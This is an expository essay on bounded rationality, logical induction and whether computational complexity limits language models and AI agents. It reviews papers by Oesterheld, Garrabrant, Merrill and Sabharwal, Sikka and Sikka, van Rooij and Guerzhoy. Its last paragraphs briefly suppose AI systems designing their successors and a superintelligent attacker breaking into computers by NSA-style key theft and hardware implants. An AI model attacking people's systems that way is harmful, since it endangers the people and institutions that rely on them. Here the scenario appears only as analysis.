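An agent could use these probabilities to choose the option with the highest expected reward, but this can fail when rewards depend on how the agent chooses. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example with two options. The first pays 0.5. The second pays 1 if the agent's program picks the first option on this problem, and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew every consequence of its own program would know which option it was about to pick and that the other would pay more.

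Oesterheld and colleagues instead judge an agent by how it learns over an endless series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. In their theory, a hypothesis is a program that recommends an option for each decision and promises a reward. The agent also estimates its own reward each time, and it has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
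- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that in round t the agent can take either 0.4 or the 2ᵗth binary digit of π. One hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis give an average reward of 0.5, so it can't keep rejecting the hypothesis, and its estimate must eventually reach 0.49. The same argument applies to promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. Since the estimates can't stay above the rewards on average, the agent has to earn an average of 0.5, and it can do that only by taking the digit in nearly every round. If the alternative were 0.6, it would have to learn to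 take the 0.6. In the example with the self-referential option, it learns to take the certain 0.5.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that such agents exist by constructing one that holds an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. If a hypothesis promises 0.9 but delivers 0.5 on average, it loses an average of 0.4 each time it wins with a full bid, so its wealth soon runs out. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance so it can be tested again. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so the agent loses less and less reward on average by following bad hypotheses.

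This agent needs only slightly more time than its hypotheses. If each hypothesis takes at most about g(t) steps in round t, the agent can run in about g(t) × q(t) steps, where q can grow as slowly as we like. The agent can't stay within the same limit as the hypotheses, because one of them could then compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it would never test the hypothesis.

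Russell and Subramanian's standard requires the best program that a machine can run, which is usually very hard to find. Oesterheld and colleagues can construct their agent for any list of hypotheses that a program can generate, but it is guaranteed to behave well only in the long run. When two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, they can settle on cooperation, although each considers only the current round. They can also settle close to any other pattern of play that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves, so the theory doesn't predict that they will cooperate.

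### How long is the long run?

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The reasoner has to simulate n traders, check their possible losses against every combination of truth values not yet ruled out, and search for prices for all the statements at once, whereas a trader needs to find only a few wrong prices. The number of combinations can double with each added statement. The paper gives no running time, because the running time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational numbers. The algorithm also cannot focus on the statements that matter for a decision.

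Convergence is a more serious problem than speed, because no program can compute how long it will take. Suppose a program could compute, for every theorem and every margin of error, a deadline after which the price stays within that margin of $1. We could then determine whether any statement is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching for a price that is outside some margin after the deadline for that margin. If the statement is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price settles somewhere below $1 and the second search succeeds. But no program can decide which statements of arithmetic are theorems, so no program can compute the deadlines.

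Rob, who wrote *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, argues in the discussion of it that the criterion is too weak to identify good reasoners. It requires that no trader can win an unlimited amount, but not that the reasoner corrects the error a trader is exploiting by any particular time. If the algorithm stopped adding traders after some enormous number, it would lose all its guarantees, yet nobody alive would see any difference in its output. Rob compares two ways of finding where a function equals zero: Newton's method, which homes in on the answer, and trying all the rational numbers in an arbitrary order, which eventually gets arbitrarily close but is useless.

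Another participant, Vadim, replies that much of theoretical computer science is about behaviour in the limit, and that proving such a reasoner exists is a step towards stronger results. He says no reasoner could learn all patterns equally fast, because two patterns may look the same for a very long time. He suggests listing traders by program length, so that the reasoner learns simple patterns first, and points out that constructions of this kind also bound the number of mistakes.

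We can calculate such a limit for the algorithm above. The combined trader never gains more than $1, and its other traders never lose more than $2 in total, so trader k with a budget of b dollars can never win more than 3 × 2^(k + b) dollars. For the tenth trader with a budget of $1, this limit is $6,144, or about 31,000 bets at 20 cents each. For the hundredth trader with the same budget, it is about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars. If the list runs in order of program length, a trader whose shortest program has 100 bits joins around day 10³⁰ or later.

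Limiting the number of mistakes also doesn't limit how long the market takes to correct its prices. The trader that sells sevens one at a time places its fifth bet on day 65,536 and doesn't learn the result until day 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Cleverer traders would correct the price sooner, as Garrabrant and colleagues note about similar examples. Rob is still right about the criterion, since a market can meet it even if its prices are absurd for any finite number of days. Vadim's reply works better as a defence of the algorithm, which has properties that the criterion doesn't require.

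The auction of Oesterheld and colleagues is fast in each round but can take very many rounds to learn. In one version, hypothesis i receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. Suppose the first hypothesis always recommends a safe option worth 0.6 and promises exactly 0.6. Even if the tenth hypothesis recommends an option worth 0.9, it needs about 6 × 10²⁵ rounds to accumulate enough allowance to outbid the first.

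### Which rivals should count?

Polynomial time is also a loose limit on a real agent's opponents, since even a trader that takes n²⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient. Garrabrant and colleagues reply that their framework doesn't depend on this class, which they chose for mathematical convenience. Limiting traders to about n² steps would produce a reasoner that runs faster but notices fewer patterns.

*Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* calls the choice of polynomial time "rather arbitrary" and proves that the classes are closely connected. If we take a logical inductor for polynomial-time traders and keep only certain days, spaced further and further apart, we get one that withstands exponential-time traders. This works because the numbers of the selected days grow so fast that time polynomial in the day number can be exponential in the number of days selected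 so far. The choice of class therefore partly determines how quickly a reasoner has to learn, which a guarantee in the limit does not specify.

Oesterheld and colleagues let the designer choose the hypotheses the agent is compared with, such as all programs of 8 megabytes or all neural networks with three layers. This suits a real machine better than polynomial time does, but the agent then only has to do well compared with those hypotheses.

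### Statements that nobody can settle, and other later work

Both theories make the most sense for questions that eventually get an answer, as every question about a single digit of π does. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) considers statements that no finite amount of checking can confirm or refute. One example is the claim that, in an infinite grid of black and white squares, some column is black all the way down. A market cannot reliably pay out on this claim by checking on day t whether any of the first t columns is black in its first t rows. If column 1 is black for only its first row, column 2 for only its first two rows, and so on, column t passes the check on day t, so the answer is yes every day even though no column is black all the way down. Logical induction partly avoids this difficulty by valuing a trader's shares under every way the open statements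 could turn out, so a trader can profit from inconsistent prices even if nobody ever settles the statements.

Other researchers want probabilities that rest on arguments instead of track records. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) contrasts a logical inductor, which gives more weight to methods that have predicted well so far, with a heuristic estimator, which would estimate a quantity from informal arguments about it. The estimator would treat two quantities as independent until an argument shows a connection between them.

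*Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests using logical induction in games between programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. If its computation is limited and it doesn't find a proof in time, it has no estimate of what the opponent will do. A logical inductor would assign a probability to the statement "the opponent cooperates" and revise it while the search continues.

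## Language models: can complexity theory set limits on artificial agents?

Logical inductors are too slow to use, but people already give practical tasks to language models, programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some writers have used complexity theory to argue that there are tasks these systems, or any AI system, can never do reliably. In its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

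1. Some tasks that people want done, such as planning the shortest delivery route, belong to NP-hard problems. (This is about problems.)
2. If P and NP differ, no algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem exactly in polynomial time. (This is about a problem and all algorithms for it.)
3. An AI system, together with any programs it calls, is an algorithm running on a computer that is at most polynomially faster than the idealised machines of complexity theory. (This is about algorithms.)
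4. The system will meet instances that it can't solve exactly in the time available. (This is about instances.)
5. For those instances, only an exact answer is good enough. (This is about what the agent needs.)

The first three premises are fairly safe. They imply that for any AI system and any NP-hard problem, there are instances on which the system is slow or wrong. The same is true of people, if brains are no more than polynomially faster than computers. To conclude that a system will fail at its actual work, we also need the last two premises, and P ≠ NP implies neither of them.

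Some critics have looked for a tighter limit specific to language models, based on how much computation a model does for each word.

### A fixed amount of work for each token

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most are transformers, networks that pass the text through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, the model updates a list of numbers for every token, using the lists of earlier tokens. After the last layer, it picks the next token, adds it to the text and starts again.

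In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) counted the operations in one pass through Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with about 3 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Any 17-token prompt took 109,243,372,873 operations, whether it asked the model to explain renewable energy or solve a small algebra puzzle.

They estimate that a pass takes about N² × d operations, where N is the number of tokens and d is the length of each token's list. For this model d is 3,072, so the formula gives fewer than a million operations for 17 tokens, over 100,000 times too few. The measured count is 6.4 billion operations per token, almost exactly two per parameter. The N² term becomes important only in long texts.

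Held–Karp finds the shortest tour of 20 cities in about 420 million steps, so the number of operations alone doesn't stop the model from finding it while producing a single token. A more serious limit is that the model does most of its operations in parallel, and only its 28 layers run one after another.

Suppose five people sit in five seats, a prompt lists n swaps between seats, and a language model has to name the person who ends up in seat 1. A person would follow the swaps one at a time. A transformer that must answer at once has the same number of layers for ten swaps as for ten million. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), earlier research had shown that such transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve these problems if their components can take majority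 votes. TC⁰ includes multiplying and sorting long lists of numbers, but most experts believe that it doesn't include the seating problem.

If they are right, no amount of training can make a fixed transformer answer the seating question at once for every n. It could still answer for all lists up to some length. For example, a model could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which would take ten rounds for 1,024 swaps.

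### Writing out the steps

The model can avoid this limit by writing down the seating after each swap. Everything it writes becomes part of its input, so each new line requires only one easy update. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought, and reasoning models generate a lot of it before they answer. Merrill and Sabharwal calculated how much a chain of thought helps for an input of n tokens.

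| Tokens written before the answer | Problems that transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need no more than about log n bits of memory |
| About n | Every problem that a finite automaton can solve, including the seating problem, and some others |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

To prove the last row, they show that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. A Turing machine stores its data in numbered cells and may return to a cell after a long time, so the transformer has to find what it last wrote there. It can do this by representing cell q as the list (q, 1, −q, −1), scaled to have length 1. To compare cells q and k, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, which gives

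(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)).

This equals 1 only if q = k, so the transformer can find the right cell by picking the highest value. For cells 3 and 2 the value is 0.99, but for cells 1,000 and 999 it is within a trillionth of 1. The transformer therefore needs more precise numbers as the text gets longer, which the proof allows.

The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find them. It also assumes a slightly idealised transformer, and Merrill and Sabharwal think running a large model a polynomial number of times is probably impractical. Still, the theorem shows that a transformer with enough written steps has the same limit as an ordinary computer, up to a polynomial factor.

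Sikka and Sikka mention models that can handle a million tokens at a time. If each elementary step takes one token, a million tokens are enough to sort about 60,000 names with merge sort or to assign 100 workers to 100 jobs with the Hungarian method, but with Held–Karp they are enough to find the shortest tour of only 12 cities.

### Does the cost of one pass limit an agent?

Sikka and Sikka make the much stronger claim that if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is less than N, a language model or an agent based on one "will unavoidably hallucinate". They count even a correct answer as a hallucination if the model didn't carry out the task properly.

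Their proof relies on the time-hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. It implies, for example, that some problems can be solved in about n³ steps but not in about n². A model that makes only one pass must therefore fail on some problems. However, the theorem doesn't show that any particular task is one of them, and three of the paper's own examples are not convincing:

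- Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes n³ multiplications by the school method. But the prompt has to contain both tables, so N is at least 2n². For n = 20, N² is at least 640,000, while the task takes 8,000 multiplications, which is well within the paper's limit.
- Listing every string of k tokens from a vocabulary of n takes exponential time. The paper makes the same claim about counting the strings, but the answer is simply nᵏ.
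- Checking that a tour of 20 cities is the shortest takes about 10¹⁷ comparisons, according to the paper, because it assumes a comparison with every other tour, which Held–Karp avoids.

In the last two examples, Sikka and Sikka measure one algorithm's running time and treat it as the time the task requires. Simon's 1976 argument has the same gap. They also use the tour example to argue that one agent generally can't check another's work. But the agent that did the work can often supply a proof that is quick to check, such as the multipliers that show no adequate diet costs less than €13.

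They give two reasons for doubting that reasoning models escape the limit. The first is that each pass still does only a limited amount of work. The same is true of each step any computer takes, and Merrill and Sabharwal's proof shows how limited steps add up. The second is that models can't write enough tokens for many complex tasks. This is a better reason, as the 12-city limit shows, but it depends on the size of the token budget and does not follow from the theorem.

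As evidence they cite a 2025 study by Apple researchers, who found that reasoning models fail on harder versions of the Towers of Hanoi. The puzzle is to move a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and more than a million for 20. Yet each move is easy to find, because one simply alternates between moving the smallest disk, always in the same direction round the pegs, and making the only legal move with another disk.

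The difficulty therefore comes from the length of the answer, not from NP-hardness. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it will complete the 10-disk puzzle in about 36% of attempts and the 15-disk puzzle almost never. Its accuracy on whole puzzles can collapse even if its error rate per move stays the same.

To test whether NP-hardness matters for language models, researchers would need a task whose answer stays short while the search for it grows. Tour problems are suitable, since the answer for 20 cities is a list of 20 names. Assignment problems of the same sizes, which are in P, would provide a comparison, as with human participants. Researchers would also have to choose the instances carefully, because a simple heuristic may solve many of them.

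An agent that can run other programs doesn't have to write out every step. It can write a short Held–Karp program that an ordinary computer will use to find the best tour of 20 cities in under a second. It can also send a formula to a SAT solver, or choose between several solvers as a portfolio does. Sikka and Sikka accept that combined systems and groups of models can do more than a single model, so their theorem doesn't limit such agents. The agent may still write a faulty program, and the second premise still applies to the agent and its programs together.

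### Can a machine learn human-like behaviour from data?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that creating a system with human-like cognition is intractable. They allow that human thinking itself may be tractable, in line with van Rooij's earlier thesis, but argue that finding a suitable program by learning from examples is not.

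They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw perfect examples from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. She may use any learning method, present or future, and must find a program of at most K bits. If B is the set of possible behaviours and B_s the set of human-like ones in situation s, the program's chance of choosing a human-like behaviour has to be at least

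|B_s| / |B| + ε(n),

where n is the length of the description of the situation. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, but it can't shrink faster than some fixed power of n. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, so that a random choice succeeds 1% of the time. With a margin of 1/n² and n = 100, the program has to succeed only 1.01% of the time. Dr Ingenia doesn't even have to find such a program every time she tries.

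The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. We receive examples of inputs x with answers y, each 0 or 1, and a promise that either some short, fast program always predicts y from x, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these cases apart is intractable under standard assumptions. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, we could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. A program that beat chance would show that the first case is true, and repeated failure would point to the second. This would give us a fast way to tell the cases apart, so under the same assumptions no such learning method exists.

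Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that differ greatly from human minds, however impressive they seem. They also reject the claim that human-level AI is inevitable.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the argument uses D in two senses. D is first the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. The reduction gives Dr Ingenia's method the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which need not resemble human behaviour. A method that works only on human behaviour could fail on these examples, and then the reduction would not work.

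Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out learning that is known to be possible. The mathematics stays the same if we replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs", yet computers have learned to label the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. He compares the mistake to calling a particular formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete, when a fast algorithm can solve that formula if every clause has only two entries.

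Van Rooij and colleagues defend their result as a lower bound, because Dr Ingenia has perfect data and a very easy target, while real engineers have neither. Guerzhoy replies that they made her task easier in these ways but harder in another, by requiring her to learn from any distribution. This objection seems decisive against the proof, but it doesn't show that learning human behaviour is tractable, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does.

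One could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, including ones that scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can learn the rule from inputs and outputs. Guerzhoy answers that the learning problem may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps people wrote down. If the data omit those steps, the problem may be hard only because the relevant information is hidden, as when a learner must predict coded messages without the key.

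In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation*, Guerzhoy (2026) adds an argument from evolution. A physical process on Earth produced creatures that use language, so if producing them is intractable, he argues, either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. But intractability describes how the work grows over infinitely many instances, whereas evolution produced brains of limited size over billions of years. That success is compatible with P ≠ NP and needn't have been exponentially unlikely.

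### Easier instances and good-enough answers

Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes the general argument at several points. In practice, people and programs often face instances that are much easier than the worst case, and they can use any structure those instances have. Branwen notes that researchers have found the exact shortest tour for as many as 85,900 cities, for which the Held–Karp formula gives a number of steps almost 26,000 digits long. This counts against the fourth premise, at least for some large instances.

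The fifth premise often fails too. For a map of 1,904,711 cities around the world, researchers have found a tour within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Few delivery companies would notice the excess, which is less than half a kilometre in every thousand. An agent can also change the task, as warehouse owners do when they put markings on the floor so that their robots don't need to navigate as well as a person would.

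Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, suggested that people who work on computationally hard problems need not fear for their jobs. Branwen replies that chess and Go are also computationally hard, yet programs already beat the best human players. The hardness theorems for these games concern boards of every size, whereas people play on one or a few sizes, and a program can win without playing perfectly. Branwen also quotes Aaronson, who points out that robots would only need better heuristics than ours to defeat humanity, not a fast way to solve every NP-hard problem.

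Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, which can make one agent faster than another that uses the same algorithm. Constant factors matter less for exponential algorithms, since a computer a thousand times faster lets Held–Karp handle only about nine more cities in the same time. Branwen answers that a small advantage can still have large consequences. For example, if two firms bid for the same delivery contract, the one with slightly shorter routes may win the whole contract.

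The writer Ramez Naam applied the argument to AI systems that design their own successors. He supposed that designing a mind of intelligence N takes work proportional to N². By his estimate, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. But his estimate gives the AI less time than the team had. A team of intelligence 1 needs four units of work to build an AI of intelligence 2. The AI works twice as fast, so in the same time it does eight units and builds a successor of intelligence √8, or about 2.8. The next two generations reach about 3.4 and 3.7, and later ones level off at 4.

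Naam is therefore right that progress levels off under his rule if every generation has the same time and computers. Branwen objects to this assumption. If each generation has twice as many computers as the one before, intelligence doubles every generation under the same rule. Naam's N² is also a guess, since no one has proved how hard it is to design a mind.

The LessWrong post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. It argues that NP-hardness rules out a fast method for arbitrary instances, but a particular instance may have a regularity that someone can exploit. One reader replied that intelligence must eventually reduce to trying options, and that the number of options grows explosively. The author answered that engineers design computer chips without trying every possible design.

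The post's claim is too strong, because the argument works well for breaking codes. A good cipher uses a random key, so almost every instance is hard, and an almost correct key is useless. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a billion billion per second would take about ten trillion years. The last two premises hold here if no shortcut exists. Assuming that no shortcut exists is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP, because it concerns typical instances as well as the worst ones. The Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) suggests that AI and other advances have already brought most of the benefits people expected from P = NP, while codes remain unbreakable.

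The LessWrong post also predicts that some codes will withstand even a superintelligent attacker, but says this probably wouldn't protect anyone, because the attacker could go after the computer instead. Spies already do this, and Branwen lists methods used by the US National Security Agency, including stealing keys, tapping cables and intercepting computers during delivery to add hidden hardware.
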